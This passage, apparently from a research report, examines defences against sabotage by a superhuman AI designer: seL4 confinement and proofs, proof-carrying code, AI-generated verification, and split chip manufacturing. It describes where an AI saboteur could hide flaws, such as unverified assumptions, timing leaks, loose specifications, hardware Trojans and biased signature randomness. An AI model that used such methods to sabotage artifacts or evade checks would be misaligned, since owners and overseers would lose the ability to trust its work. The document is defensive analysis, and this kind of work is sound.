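A verified microkernel would thus have eliminated 40 percent of the flaws, and 96 percent would no longer have been critical. One of the 43 partly contained flaws was in a driver for a common Linux file system. On a microkernel, the flaw could still have exposed every stored file, but it could not have crashed the kernel. An application that encrypted its files with its own key would also have kept them secret.

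The study describes a best case, because nobody had built its hypothetical operating system and most existing applications do not protect themselves from the services they use. Heiser also helped create seL4. Biggs and colleagues put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points, which would not change the overall conclusion.

A more serious limitation is that these flaws were presumably almost all accidental, while a saboteur can choose to plant one that confinement does not contain. One of the five unaffected flaws was in a phone's touchscreen driver, which needed access to a shared connection inside the phone. The driver could also use that connection to replace the program that starts the phone, and so take control before the kernel was running. A saboteur would therefore want to write the touchscreen driver, or any other component with a dangerous permission. Engineers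 can look for such components and remove the danger, for example by making the phone reject startup code without a valid signature. But they first have to realize that a permission is dangerous, and a much more skilled saboteur may know of dangers they do not.

### When the output is the danger

Confinement limits what a component can reach, but does not make its output correct. Suppose an AI system designs a bridge on a computer with no network connection and can write only to one file. It cannot steal data or tamper with other programs, but its plan may include a joint that will crack after ten years. Confinement will not keep that plan from the builders, because the system is useful only if they receive it.

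The same gap exists in HACMS. Cofer and colleagues assume that any command from an authorized user is legitimate, even one that would destroy the aircraft. Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, object that this leaves drones open to commands that are genuine and correctly formed but harmful. They add a monitor that checks each command against safety rules. This helps only if people can write down what makes a command unsafe, which is much harder to do for a bridge plan.

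Confinement is therefore most useful when a component would need more access to do harm than it needs to do its job. A network driver does not need the keys, so engineers can withhold them. Confinement helps less if one designer writes several components. If a saboteur wrote both the driver and the cryptography component in the earlier example, the cryptography component could hide a key in the messages it normally sends, and the driver could pass it on. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the approach is less beneficial when security depends on too many trusted components or very large ones.

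### Who writes the core

The defense also fails if the saboteur wrote the core, since a backdoor there can bypass every restriction. Anderson's panel recognized this danger and wanted the security functions confined to one or a few modules, written in a secure environment by people with full security clearance.

Supporters of small cores can reply that people need to write the core only once and can then leave it alone. An AI system could write the drivers, file systems and applications around it. The history of L4, the microkernel family that includes seL4, gives this reply some support. L4 kernels grew from about 6,000 lines to 9,000 in 20 years, according to Biggs and colleagues, while Linux grew by millions. People also finished the first verified version of seL4 well before AI systems could have written it, so a core without a superhuman author already exists.

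Leaving seL4 unchanged is harder. Heiser reports that the proofs cover it only when it runs on a single processor core, although most modern computers have several. A version with better control over how programs share processor time is due for verification in 2027. New processors will bring further changes, and each change gives a superhuman designer another chance to offer help that could conceal sabotage.

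People must also control the configuration, which determines the capabilities each component gets. A system like the drone's contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, too many to assign reliably by hand. Engineers therefore write a short description of the components and their permitted connections, and a tool generates the full configuration, along with a proof that it matches the description. People can read this description even if they cannot follow the code inside the components, but they would still have to write it themselves or check every connection that an AI system proposed.

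The safest choice may be to keep an old, verified kernel on hardware it supports. The owners would have to accept a slower and less capable computer than a superhuman designer could offer.

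## Requiring the designer to prove that the artifact meets its specification

Supporters of formal proof think people could safely accept new work from a designer of any skill, as long as the work comes with a formal proof that it meets its specification. A formal proof is an argument in a precise logical language, in which every step follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule. A simple program called a proof checker checks each step. If any step breaks the rules, the owner rejects the work without having to find what is wrong with it.

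Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and argues that it doesn't matter if the AI makes up nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and force the AI to try again. The same reasoning applies to sabotage. A false statement has no valid proof, however skilled the designer is, so a saboteur would need a soundness bug, an error that makes the checker accept something false, to get a false claim past the checker.

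### Checking a proof without searching for one

Finding a proof can take an enormous search, while checking one only involves following its steps. A small example shows the difference. Suppose *x* and *y* are each either true or false. These four conditions, known as clauses, cannot all hold at once:

- *x* or *y*
- *x* or not *y*
- not *x* or *y*
- not *x* or not *y*

Anyone can confirm this by trying all four combinations of *x* and *y*. But the number of combinations doubles with each extra variable, and with 300 variables there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A designer who has found out that a set of clauses cannot all be true can save everyone else the search by supplying a certificate, which is evidence that lets a simple program confirm the answer. For these four clauses, the certificate has two lines:

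1. *x* must be true.
2. The clauses contradict each other.

The checker tests a line by assuming it is false and drawing only forced conclusions. A conclusion is forced when all but one part of a clause are false, so the remaining part must be true.

For line 1, the checker assumes that *x* is false. The clause "*x* or *y*" then forces *y* to be true. But that makes both parts of "*x* or not *y*" false, which is impossible. So *x* must be true, and the checker adds this to its list of facts.

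For line 2, the checker starts from the fact that *x* is true. The clause "not *x* or *y*" forces *y* to be true, and both parts of "not *x* or not *y*" are then false. This time the checker assumed nothing beyond what it had already confirmed, so the four clauses cannot all be true.

The checker never has to guess or try alternatives, and it treats each line the same way, however long the certificate is. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled a question about Pythagorean triples with a certificate of about 200 terabytes. A program could check it, though it was too long for a person to read.

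Suppose a dishonest designer submits the same two lines as proof that the first three clauses alone cannot all be true. This claim is false, because all three are true when *x* and *y* are both true. Line 1 passes as before. At line 2 the checker derives that *x* and *y* are true, finds no broken clause and can derive nothing more, so it rejects the certificate. A more skilled designer could not have written a certificate that passes, because the claim is false.

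Engineers can turn questions about programs into clauses like these. For example, the clauses can describe a run of up to 1,000 steps in which a program writes outside its own memory. A certificate that the clauses cannot all be true then proves that no such run exists. Proofs about runs of any length need a more expressive logic, but the checker still only has to verify each step of the proof.

### Proof-carrying code

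In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee used this idea to run programs from strangers safely, and named the method proof-carrying code. They tried it on packet filters, small programs that pick out the network messages an application wants. Packet filters run fastest inside the kernel, where a malicious one could take over the whole machine. The method works as follows:

1. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy. In this case, a filter could read only the message and a small scratch area of memory, and could write only to the scratch area.
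2. The designer sends the filter's machine code together with a proof.
3. The owner's computer goes through the machine code one instruction at a time and writes out a formula that is true only if the code obeys the policy.
4. A proof checker confirms that the proof establishes exactly this formula.
5. The kernel runs the code with no further safety checks.

Step 3 prevents a designer from sending a proof about some other, harmless program. If anyone alters the code on its way to the owner, the formula usually changes and the proof no longer fits. If the proof still fits, the altered code also obeys the policy. Necula and Lee checked a filter in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and it then ran faster than filters that relied on run-time safety checks.

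The owner doesn't need to know who wrote the filter or how, but must still trust the program that writes the formula, the checker, the processor and the policy. This policy covered only memory and similar matters, so a designer could have supplied a filter that satisfied it but quietly dropped certain messages.

### The chain of proofs behind seL4

The developers of seL4 have proved much more about their microkernel than Necula and Lee's policy required. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes a chain with four levels:

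- **Security properties.** Integrity means that a program cannot change data without permission, confidentiality that it cannot learn data without permission, and availability that it cannot interfere with other programs' access to resources.
- **Abstract specification.** This states precisely what each kernel operation does, without going into how.
- **The kernel's C code.**
- **The binary compiled from it.**

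A proof links each level to the next. Let *B*, *C* and *S* be the sets of behaviors that the binary, the C code and the specification allow, and let *I* be the set of behaviors that preserve integrity. The proofs establish that *B* ⊆ *C* ⊆ *S* ⊆ *I*, so nothing the binary does can violate integrity. Confidentiality needs a more careful argument because it concerns what a program could infer by comparing different possible runs.

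The link between the specification and the C code, known as functional correctness, was finished first, in 2009. People can now work out what the kernel will do from the specification alone. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the simplest version of the specification at about 3,000 lines, less than a third the length of the C code.

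The last link deals with the compiler. Heiser notes that GCC, which the developers use, has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and probably contains bugs. The C language is also ambiguous, so GCC could interpret a line of code differently than the proof does. In July 2026, the developers had to work around a version of GCC that mistranslated the code for one of seL4's system calls.

Instead of verifying GCC, they check what it produces, a method known as translation validation:

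1. One tool converts the machine code into a logical description of its effects, using a formal model of the processor's instructions.
2. Another converts the C code, as the correctness proof interprets it, into a description of the same form.
3. Automatic solvers then try to prove, function by function, that the two descriptions always have the same effect.

Step 3 fails if GCC makes a mistake that changes what the kernel does, or if GCC contains Thompson's backdoor and inserts something into the kernel. Translation validation can detect such an attack without the second, unrelated compiler that diverse double-compiling needs. However, this step depends on several large solvers. The seL4 Foundation says work is under way to move the whole step into Isabelle, the proof assistant used for the rest of the chain. Isabelle is designed so that people have to trust only a small amount of code.

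The full chain exists for only some processors. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later announcements from Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the verification work.

| Processor | C code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary matches C code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, with virtual machines | Yes | No | No |
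| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, with new time controls | Yes (June 2026) | Not yet | Not yet |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes (August 2026) | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No |

The Foundation's list omits the binary proof for 64-bit RISC-V, but *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021) announced it, and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* also includes it. Most PCs have x86 processors, for which nobody has proved the security properties. On 64-bit Arm, the type of processor in most phones, users still have to trust the compiler.

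### What the seL4 proofs take for granted

The proofs hold only under certain assumptions. The main ones are:

- The processor does what its published instruction set says, and nothing disturbs its memory physically.
- The handwritten assembly code, the startup code and the code that manages the processor's caches are correct.
- The kernel runs on a single processor core.
- Hardware devices do not write to memory they shouldn't. The proofs do not cover the IOMMU, which restricts them.
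- Whoever configured the system gave each program only the capabilities it should have.
- Isabelle and its logic are sound.

The confidentiality proof also does not cover timing. A program that holds a secret could signal it to another program by making some operations take slightly longer, and the proof would still hold.

The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the proof was completed, despite constant testing and more than a decade of use. Over the same period, people found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the unverified code in kernel versions that count as verified.

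Some of the defects were serious. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes one that let a program with enough capabilities crash the whole system on certain 32-bit Arm processors by requesting a cache operation on memory that the kernel had already disconnected. Every earlier version contained the flaw, including the verified ones, because the proofs assumed that cache operations work. The proofs missed another flaw, which let one program overwrite a processor register belonging to another, because they also assumed that the kernel saves and restores registers correctly when it switches between programs. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the next release fixed further problems in code that the proofs don't cover, some of which Anthropic had reported.

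These flaws were presumably accidental, but they suggest that a saboteur of seL4 would hide a flaw in what the proofs assume rather than in the proved code. Reviewers have much less to read there, since seL4 has only about 600 lines of assembly code. But the cache flaw survived for years in these parts, which the Foundation describes as thoroughly reviewed. The owner must still rely on inspection for this small part of the system.

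A very capable designer might also attack the assumption about hardware. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly reads locations in its own memory, fast enough to flip bits in neighboring memory. A program could therefore come with a valid proof that it never accesses the kernel's memory and still flip bits there.

### What a proof costs now that AI can write it

According to Heiser, proving that seL4's C code meets its specification took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code, or about 24 lines of proof per line of code. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the effort at about 20 person-years, which presumably includes the reusable tools that Heiser leaves out. Later additions have brought the proofs to well over a million lines.

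The effort of proof grows roughly with the square of the specification's length. At that rate, a kernel with a specification ten times as long would have taken about 1,100 person-years, unless its developers could divide it into parts and verify each separately. Few organizations could afford this, which is why people long regarded proof as a method for small and unusually important programs.

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested how much of the seL4 proof work a small language model can do. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on existing seL4 proofs, adding an explanation of what each step achieves. It proved 51.67 percent of 660 seL4 theorems. The best earlier result was 27.06 percent, which GPT-4 achieved on a different set of 340 theorems.

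He and colleagues built a system that searches for a proof one step at a time. A language model suggests next steps, and Isabelle tries them out. Other tools repair steps that fail and look for counterexamples, so that the search doesn't waste time on false statements. This system proved up to 77.6 percent of the theorems in another seL4 benchmark, on which an earlier system had proved 88 out of 1,077. When experts worked with it, their proof-writing effort fell by an average of 79.8 percent. The two benchmarks contain different theorems, so the results don't show which system is better.

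Someone still has to check that an untrusted prover's proof is complete. Isabelle's "sorry" command accepts a statement without proof so that people can fill in the gap later. Zhang and colleagues counted any proof containing "sorry" as a failure, and an owner who receives a proof from a stranger should do the same.

Larger models have since produced proofs on a scale that no human team has attempted. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* that this took 180 million lines of proof, 900 times as many as the original seL4 proof. Machine-written proofs can be wordy, so the comparison is better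 evidence of what AI has made practical than of how much it has proved.

The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the researchers automatically turned each test into a specification, and Claude proved that no input of up to 64 MB would cause a failure. The proof for a binary of 18,000 instructions was about 600,000 lines long. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including one in the widely used libexpat library that let certain inputs overflow a block of memory.

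These proofs cover much less than seL4's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they apply to 239 specific ways of calling the libraries, on a modeled RISC-V processor running a modeled version of Linux. They establish that the program will exit normally, but not that its output is correct. In one case, Claude went further and proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard.

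In November 2026, Google DeepMind used its AlphaProof Code AI agents to verify the core cryptographic protections in the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote over three million lines of proof, covering the protections down to individual machine instructions (Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*).

The seL4 community is also starting to use AI agents for more than proofs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) includes a talk by John Hatcliff about agents that design components for seL4 systems, write their code and verify it. At set points, people check the design and the properties to be proved. In another talk, June Andronick reported that the draft European cybersecurity standard for operating systems now lists formal verification among its security measures. Previously, a manufacturer with a verified system would still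 have had to produce weaker evidence, such as the results of a tool that scans for memory errors.

### Ruling out attacks that nobody has thought of

Some formal-methods researchers argue that a specification can help defend against a superhuman attacker even though its writers cannot list attacks they have never imagined. They say that a proof of almost any useful property also rules out code injection, in which an attacker sends a program an input that makes it run the attacker's own instructions.

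A proof that a program will never do a certain thing, whatever input it receives, also rules out any input that would let an attacker run arbitrary code inside the program, because the attacker could use that code to do the forbidden thing.

The specification for an online service that adds positive numbers might say only that the answer is always positive. An attacker who could inject code could make the service answer zero, so a proof of even this loose specification is enough to exclude injection. The proof does not have to mention known techniques, such as overflowing a block of memory or stitching together fragments of the program's own code, and it also excludes techniques that nobody has invented yet.

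If this is right, Anthropic's proofs rule out more than crashes. Anyone who could run arbitrary code in one of the libraries could also make it crash, so the proofs also rule out code injection through the 239 entry points, within the size limit and the modeled environment. Nobody had to write the specifications for these proofs by hand.

The argument works because arbitrary code gives the attacker so much freedom, but a saboteur who designs the program can use a more limited flaw. The designer of the adding service could make it return a sum that is too large by one whenever the first number is 7,391. The answer would still be positive, so the proof would still succeed. A stricter specification that requires the correct sum would exclude this flaw, but the designer could still make the service leak information from the computer it runs on by answering slightly faster or slower.

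Some digital signature schemes use a fresh random number for every signature. A designer could write a signing program that picks these numbers by a secret rule. All its signatures would be valid, so the program would satisfy a specification that required only valid signatures. But the designer could use the rule to work out the owner's secret key from a single signature, and then forge the owner's signature on anything. The specification can prevent this by saying exactly how to choose the number, but only if its writers know about the danger.

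A proof can also miss sabotage that takes effect outside the part of the system it covers. The xz backdoor let its owner run any command on a victim's computer, so nobody could have proved that the whole remote-login program, with the backdoor inside it, met even a loose specification. A proof about xz's decompression functions alone might well have succeeded, because the backdoor took effect outside them, while the login program was starting up.

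Proof works best against flaws that give an attacker broad control, and worst against flaws that do damage by departing only slightly from what the owner wanted. Whether people can write specifications tight enough to exclude these slight departures is a separate problem, and a skilled designer has the greatest advantage there.

### Proofs about AI systems and the outside world

Some researchers hope to extend this approach from programs to powerful AI systems and everything they do. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that proof is the only reliable way to control AI that is smarter than people, because even the most intelligent system cannot do what is mathematically impossible. They would have AI write the software and the proofs, and would build hardware that runs only code with a proof that it meets the rules. They would also try to extract what a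 neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is much easier to prove things about.

David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a more general framework with three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* in 2024. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Where certainty is impossible, the verifier may instead prove an upper limit on the probability of harm.

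For the AI-designed bridge in the previous section, the world model would describe the steel, the traffic and the weather. The specification might require a chance of collapse below one in a million over 100 years. A checker could confirm the proof without any engineer understanding the design. But if the world model leaves out a form of corrosion, a joint could crack from it despite a valid proof. A designer who understood corrosion better than the model's authors could choose such a joint on purpose.

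Proofs about software avoid much of this difficulty because the world model they need is mostly a description of the processor, and manufacturers publish what each instruction does. This helps explain why the large proofs of 2026 are all about software. Those proofs largely confirm Tegmark and Omohundro's prediction that AI would make proofs easy to produce, but nobody has written a comparable proof about how a powerful AI system will affect the physical world.

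The British research agency ARIA made the largest attempt to put the framework into practice with its £59 million Safeguarded AI program, which Dalrymple designed. The program's central idea is a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system's plans through only if they come with suitable guarantees, so that nobody has to verify the AI system itself. ARIA originally planned to fund specialized AI for building the models and proofs, but later shifted its effort toward the tools that people and AI systems would use for this work, because general-purpose AI was improving quickly.

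Progress on turning neural networks into ordinary code has been slower. In 2024 Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues described an automatic method for doing this in *Opening the AI Black Box*. They trained neural networks on 62 simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers, and their method recovered a working Python program for 32 of them. Those networks were tiny compared with a modern language model, and nobody knows whether most of what a language model has learned could be written as a program short enough to specify and verify.

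## Dividing a chip among makers so that none can sabotage it alone

The proofs about seL4 and the open-source libraries assume that the processor works as its manual describes. A foundry could break that assumption by adding a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a chip's circuit. Some chip engineers would guard against this by splitting each chip's manufacture among several companies. They think a company that sees only part of a design cannot tell where to place a precise attack.

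### What a malicious foundry could do

Most chip companies cannot afford a factory of their own. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) cites a forecast that a production line for the smallest transistors would cost $20 billion by 2020. A chip company therefore sends its finished layout, a file with the shape and position of every transistor and wire, to an outside foundry, often in another country. The foundry can use the layout to work out the netlist, a list of the chip's components and the connections between them, and then look for a good place to attack.

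Some Trojans add nothing to the circuit. Transistors work because manufacturers mix small amounts of other elements, called dopants, into the silicon. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) showed that a foundry could sabotage a circuit by changing only the type of dopant in some of its transistors. The wiring would still look right under a microscope, even next to a chip known to be good. They tried this on a circuit derived from the random-number generator in some Intel processors, a valuable target because predictable numbers can let an attacker guess secret keys. According to Yang and colleagues, giving such a Trojan a complicated trigger is difficult, so ordinary testing is more likely to expose it.

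Yang and colleagues designed a Trojan that stays dormant during tests. It is a tiny circuit, added in the empty space of a finished layout, with a capacitor that gains a little charge whenever a chosen wire switches and slowly leaks it. Normal programs rarely switch that wire, so the capacitor stays nearly empty. An attacker's program switches it rapidly until the charge passes a threshold, and the circuit then changes the bit that records whether the processor is in privileged mode. The researchers had a real processor made with this Trojan. Their attack worked, and a varied set of ordinary test programs did not trigger the Trojan. On such a processor, an attacker could take over seL4 even though every proof about its code was valid.

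When Becker and colleagues wrote, nobody had reported a hardware Trojan outside research. This is only mildly reassuring, since Trojans like these would be very hard to find.

### Splitting the layers between two foundries

Foundries build chips from the bottom up, making the transistors first and then adding layers of metal wiring joined by vertical connectors called vias. The lowest layers have the finest details and need the most advanced equipment. In split manufacturing, an advanced but untrusted foundry makes the transistors and the lowest wiring. A trusted foundry with older equipment then adds the upper wiring. The untrusted foundry can see all the components but not many of the connections between them, so it should struggle to tell which component holds the privilege bit.

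Carnegie Mellon and Stanford proposed the idea to DARPA in about 2006, according to *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020). IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, took it up in 2011 with its Trusted Integrated Chips program. The US government had closed its own chip factory at Fort Meade, and the foundries it trusted could not make everything it needed. Insights From Leading Edge's *IFTLE 167 IARPA Trusted Integrated Chips program (TIC); The Apple A7* (2013) reports that GlobalFoundries made the transistors and IBM's Burlington plant added the wiring. The program started with 130-nanometer technology and aimed to reach the far more advanced 22 nanometers within five years. By October 2013 it was moving to 65 nanometers.

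Perez and Pagliarini report that the early test chips had almost no manufacturing faults and lost about 5 percent in performance. In one comparison, memory chips from the split process ran at the same clock speed as chips made entirely by GlobalFoundries.

Finding two foundries whose technologies fit together is harder. The trusted foundry has to land its vias on wires made by the untrusted foundry. If a via has width *v* and needs a margin *m* on each side, the wire under it must be at least *v* + 2*m* wide. An old factory makes wide vias, so the wires below must be wide too, which wastes some of the space that the advanced process was supposed to save. The actual rules for modern chips are more complicated. Splitting a chip low down also cuts through ready-made blocks such as memories, which typically use four or five layers of metal, so engineers have to redesign them.

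Perez and Pagliarini found that foundries rarely cooperate with each other, and doubted that split manufacturing would catch on unless this changed.

### Guessing the hidden wiring

The layout itself gives clues to the missing connections. Layout software places connected components close together, because short wires save space and power and make the chip faster. In 2013 Jeyavijayan Rajendran, Ozgur Sinanoglu and Ramesh Karri used this to attack split manufacturing:

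1. List all the loose ends where a wire disappears into the hidden layers.
2. Pick one, and rule out partners that would make no sense, such as joining two inputs or creating a loop.
3. Connect it to the nearest remaining candidate.
4. Repeat until no loose ends are left.

This simple method recovered 96 percent of the hidden connections on average, in test circuits of up to about 3,500 components.

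Sengupta, Patnaik and colleagues (2017), in *Rethinking Split Manufacturing*, measure how much a layout gives away. Let *X* be 1 if two components are connected and 0 if they are not, and let *D* be the distance between them. The attacker's uncertainty about *X* is its entropy, H(*X*). After the attacker measures the distance, the remaining uncertainty is H(*X*|*D*). The layout therefore leaks this much information:

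I(*X*; *D*) = H(*X*) − H(*X*|*D*)

If connected components are no closer together than unconnected ones, the leak is zero. When Sengupta and colleagues moved more and more components of a test circuit to random places, the attacker's success fell roughly in proportion to the leak.

Later attacks added other clues. For example, a wire that breaks off usually points toward its destination, and a connection that would make the chip too slow is probably wrong. The results vary enormously, as these examples from Perez and Pagliarini's survey show:

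| Attack | Components in the circuit | Extra help for the attacker | Hidden connections recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest candidate | 3,513 | None | 94% |
| Distance, direction, timing and other clues | 3,513 | None | 93% |
| Distance, direction, timing and other clues | 94,249 | None | 17% |
| Machine learning | 847,000 | Complete layouts to learn from | About 2% |
| Logic solver | 94,249 | A working copy of the chip | All, or an equivalent circuit |

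Size explains much of the variation, since a larger circuit has more candidates for each loose end. Design style also matters. The nearest-candidate attack did well on circuits that engineers had laid out in separate blocks, but it recovered only 42 percent of the connections when other researchers tried it on the same 3,513-component circuit laid out without blocks, as is now common. Researchers also split their circuits at different heights, and a higher split leaves fewer connections to guess.

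The machine-learning attack rarely picked the exact connection, but its list of candidates included the right one in up to 83 percent of cases. The logic solver treats the hidden wiring as a set of unknown switches and searches for settings that make the circuit behave like a working chip, so the attacker needs a working chip to compare against. A foundry that made the same chip for years could buy one from an early batch and use the attack to sabotage later ones. This would be harder with a military chip that isn't sold openly.

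These attacks date from 2013 to 2019, and Perez and Pagliarini expected machine learning to find clues in layouts that people cannot see. The low recovery rates on large circuits are therefore poor evidence of what a much more capable attacker could do.

Recovery rates also measure the wrong thing for sabotage, because a saboteur may need only a few of a chip's connections, while someone copying the chip needs nearly all of them. An attacker who guesses 2 percent of 100,000 hidden connections correctly has 2,000 right answers but doesn't know which they are, so they would be useless for most attacks. But if the privilege bit is in a part of the chip that is easy to recognize, the saboteur can ignore the rest. Memories, for instance, have such regular patterns that an attacker can identify them without seeing the upper wiring. A foundry can also do crude damage without any of this knowledge,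 for example by making chips that wear out early.

### Making the wiring harder to guess

Designers can respond by moving more wires above the split. They can also split the chip lower down, which hides more connections, but the trusted foundry then needs equipment almost as advanced as the untrusted one's. Sengupta and colleagues point out that this defeats much of the purpose of splitting the chip.

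Designers can also rearrange components so that an attacker can infer less from the distances between them. Placing components completely at random hides the connections well, but Sengupta and colleagues found that it could increase overheads such as wire length and power by up to 600 percent. Grouping components so that connected ones stay apart added much less overhead. It cut the attacker's success by an average factor of 5.3 when they split the chip at the lowest metal layer, but only 1.7 at the third.

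Satwik Patnaik and colleagues have the software lay out a deliberately wrong circuit, then correct the connections in the hidden upper wiring, so an attacker who relies on distances is misled. In the 3,513-component circuit, this reduced the recovery rate from 94 percent to zero, with less than 10 percent overhead.

Designers can also make different components look alike or fill gaps with dummies. In one simulation, making the components of an adder circuit look alike increased its area by 55 percent and slowed it by 14 percent.

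A recovery rate of zero means that a particular attack failed, but it doesn't rule out a better attack that uses other clues. Sengupta and colleagues' formula covers only the information in distances. A foundry far more skilled than the defenders might notice clues that the failed attack didn't use and the formula doesn't cover.

More recent proposals apply the idea to chiplets, small chips mounted side by side on a base called an interposer, which carries the wires between them. *2.5D Root of Trust* (2026) recommends hiding the important connections in the interposer, so that the foundries making the chiplets never see how the system fits together. *Leveraging 3D Technologies for Hardware Security* (2025) describes a version in which different foundries make the layers and a trusted foundry stacks them. *CIPHR* (2026) discusses an approach called redaction, in which designers leave the most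 sensitive parts of a chip blank and configure them after manufacture. The foundry then cannot learn from the layout what those parts will do, however well it understands the rest.

### When the attacker already has the netlist

Researchers use two threat models, or assumptions about what the attacker has. In one, the untrusted foundry has only its own part of the layout. In the other, it also has the complete netlist, perhaps from a spy inside the design company. Perez and Pagliarini argue that the second case destroys the security of split manufacturing, because the foundry already knows the connections the split was supposed to hide.

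Frank Imeson and colleagues tried to make this defense work in 2013. Even a foundry with the netlist has to work out which component on the wafer corresponds to which netlist entry. They hid enough wires that every component looked the same as at least *k* − 1 others, so a saboteur who wants to attack one particular component has to guess among *k* candidates or attack them all. But in a small test circuit, they reached *k* = 48 only by hiding every wire, which made the wiring 477 percent longer.

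This defense doesn't work against a dishonest designer, who has both the netlist and the complete layout and can tell the foundry where to insert a Trojan. The designer can also put the Trojan in the netlist without the foundry's help.

### Checking the answers instead of hiding the design

Wahby, Howald and colleagues (2016), in *Verifiable ASICs*, let the untrusted foundry see everything. An ASIC is a chip built for one particular task. In their system, Zebra, a fast chip from an untrusted foundry (the prover) does a calculation and produces a proof that the answer is right. A slower chip from a trusted foundry (the verifier) checks the proof every time.

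The alternative, doing the whole calculation on the trusted chip, can be extremely inefficient. Wahby and colleagues give the example of India, whose most advanced foundry at the time was about 100 million times worse than the state of the art, measured by chip area multiplied by energy use.

The verifier has to check the answer without redoing the calculation, so it asks random questions using a method called the sumcheck protocol. For example, suppose the prover says that the values of *f*(*a*, *b*) = *a* + 2*b* + 3*ab* add up to 9 over the four cases in which *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1.

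1. The prover adds up the two cases for *b* and sends the result as a formula in *a*, which is *g*(*a*) = 5*a* + 2. The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 2 + 7 = 9.
2. The verifier picks a random value for *a*, say 10. The prover must now show that *f*(10, 0) + *f*(10, 1) equals *g*(10), which is 52.
3. The prover sends *f*(10, *b*) as a formula in *b*, which is *h*(*b*) = 32*b* + 10. The verifier checks that *h*(0) + *h*(1) = 10 + 42 = 52.
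4. The verifier picks a random value for *b*, say 4. It works out for itself that *f*(10, 4) = 138 and checks that *h*(4) is also 138.

Suppose a dishonest prover says the total is 11. In step 1 it needs a formula for which *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 11, so it cannot send the true one. The graphs of the true and false formulas are different straight lines that cross at most once. Unless the verifier happens to pick the point where they cross, the prover begins step 2 with another false claim to defend. The same thing happens in step 3, and in step 4 the verifier computes the true value itself and exposes the lie.

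With only four cases, this saves no work. But a sum over 30 such variables has more than a billion cases, and the protocol needs only 30 rounds of questions.

Zebra breaks a calculation into layers of additions and multiplications. A sum like the one above connects the values in each layer to those in the layer before. The verifier starts with the claimed outputs and works backward until it has only a claim about the inputs, which it can check directly. All the arithmetic is modulo a large prime *p*, meaning that only the remainder after dividing by *p* counts. If the calculation has *d* layers of *G* operations and *n* outputs, the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer is less than

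(log₂ *n* + 5*d* log₂ *G*) / *p*,

with the logarithms rounded up. For 20 layers of 16,384 operations and a prime near 2⁶³, this is less than one in a quadrillion.

This limit holds for any strategy and any amount of computing power the prover has, so a wider skill gap doesn't weaken the proof protocol itself. It can weaken the hiding of wires, which works only if the foundry fails to guess the hidden connections.

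The complete system also assumes that the prover cannot break standard encryption, predict the verifier's questions, tamper with the verifier or communicate with anything else. Isolating the prover may require separate power supplies and shielding. A malicious prover can still refuse to answer, so the owner needs a safe way to shut it down.

### What verification costs

Zebra beats a trusted chip working alone only when the untrusted foundry's technology is more than a decade ahead and the calculation consists mostly of additions and multiplications, with tens of thousands of them. Wahby and colleagues modeled a trusted chip with 350-nanometer technology and an untrusted one with 7-nanometer technology. Zebra was up to three times as efficient as the trusted chip for large number-theoretic transforms, which are used in signal processing and cryptography. It was about twice as efficient for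 several hundred simultaneous operations on an elliptic curve, a common step in setting up encrypted connections. These figures come from detailed simulations and cost models, because the researchers had not manufactured the chips.

Even in these cases, Zebra uses orders of magnitude more energy than running the untrusted chip without checks. Most of that energy goes to the slow verifier. In an 8,192-point transform, the verifier's computation used about 17,000 microjoules and the prover's about 150.

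The verifier also needs fresh data for each run, which a trusted machine must prepare in advance and deliver on a hard drive. Preparing the data takes work that grows in step with the calculation. *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing*, by Wahby, Ji and colleagues, describes a successor called Giraffe and includes this preparation in its analysis of when the method is worthwhile.

Zebra is poorly suited to ordinary programs, which constantly compare numbers, manipulate individual bits and look things up in memory. Each of these operations takes many additions and multiplications to express. Zebra could protect a chip that performs one heavy numerical task, but it isn't a practical way to protect the general-purpose processor that runs seL4.

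### If an AI system designed the chip

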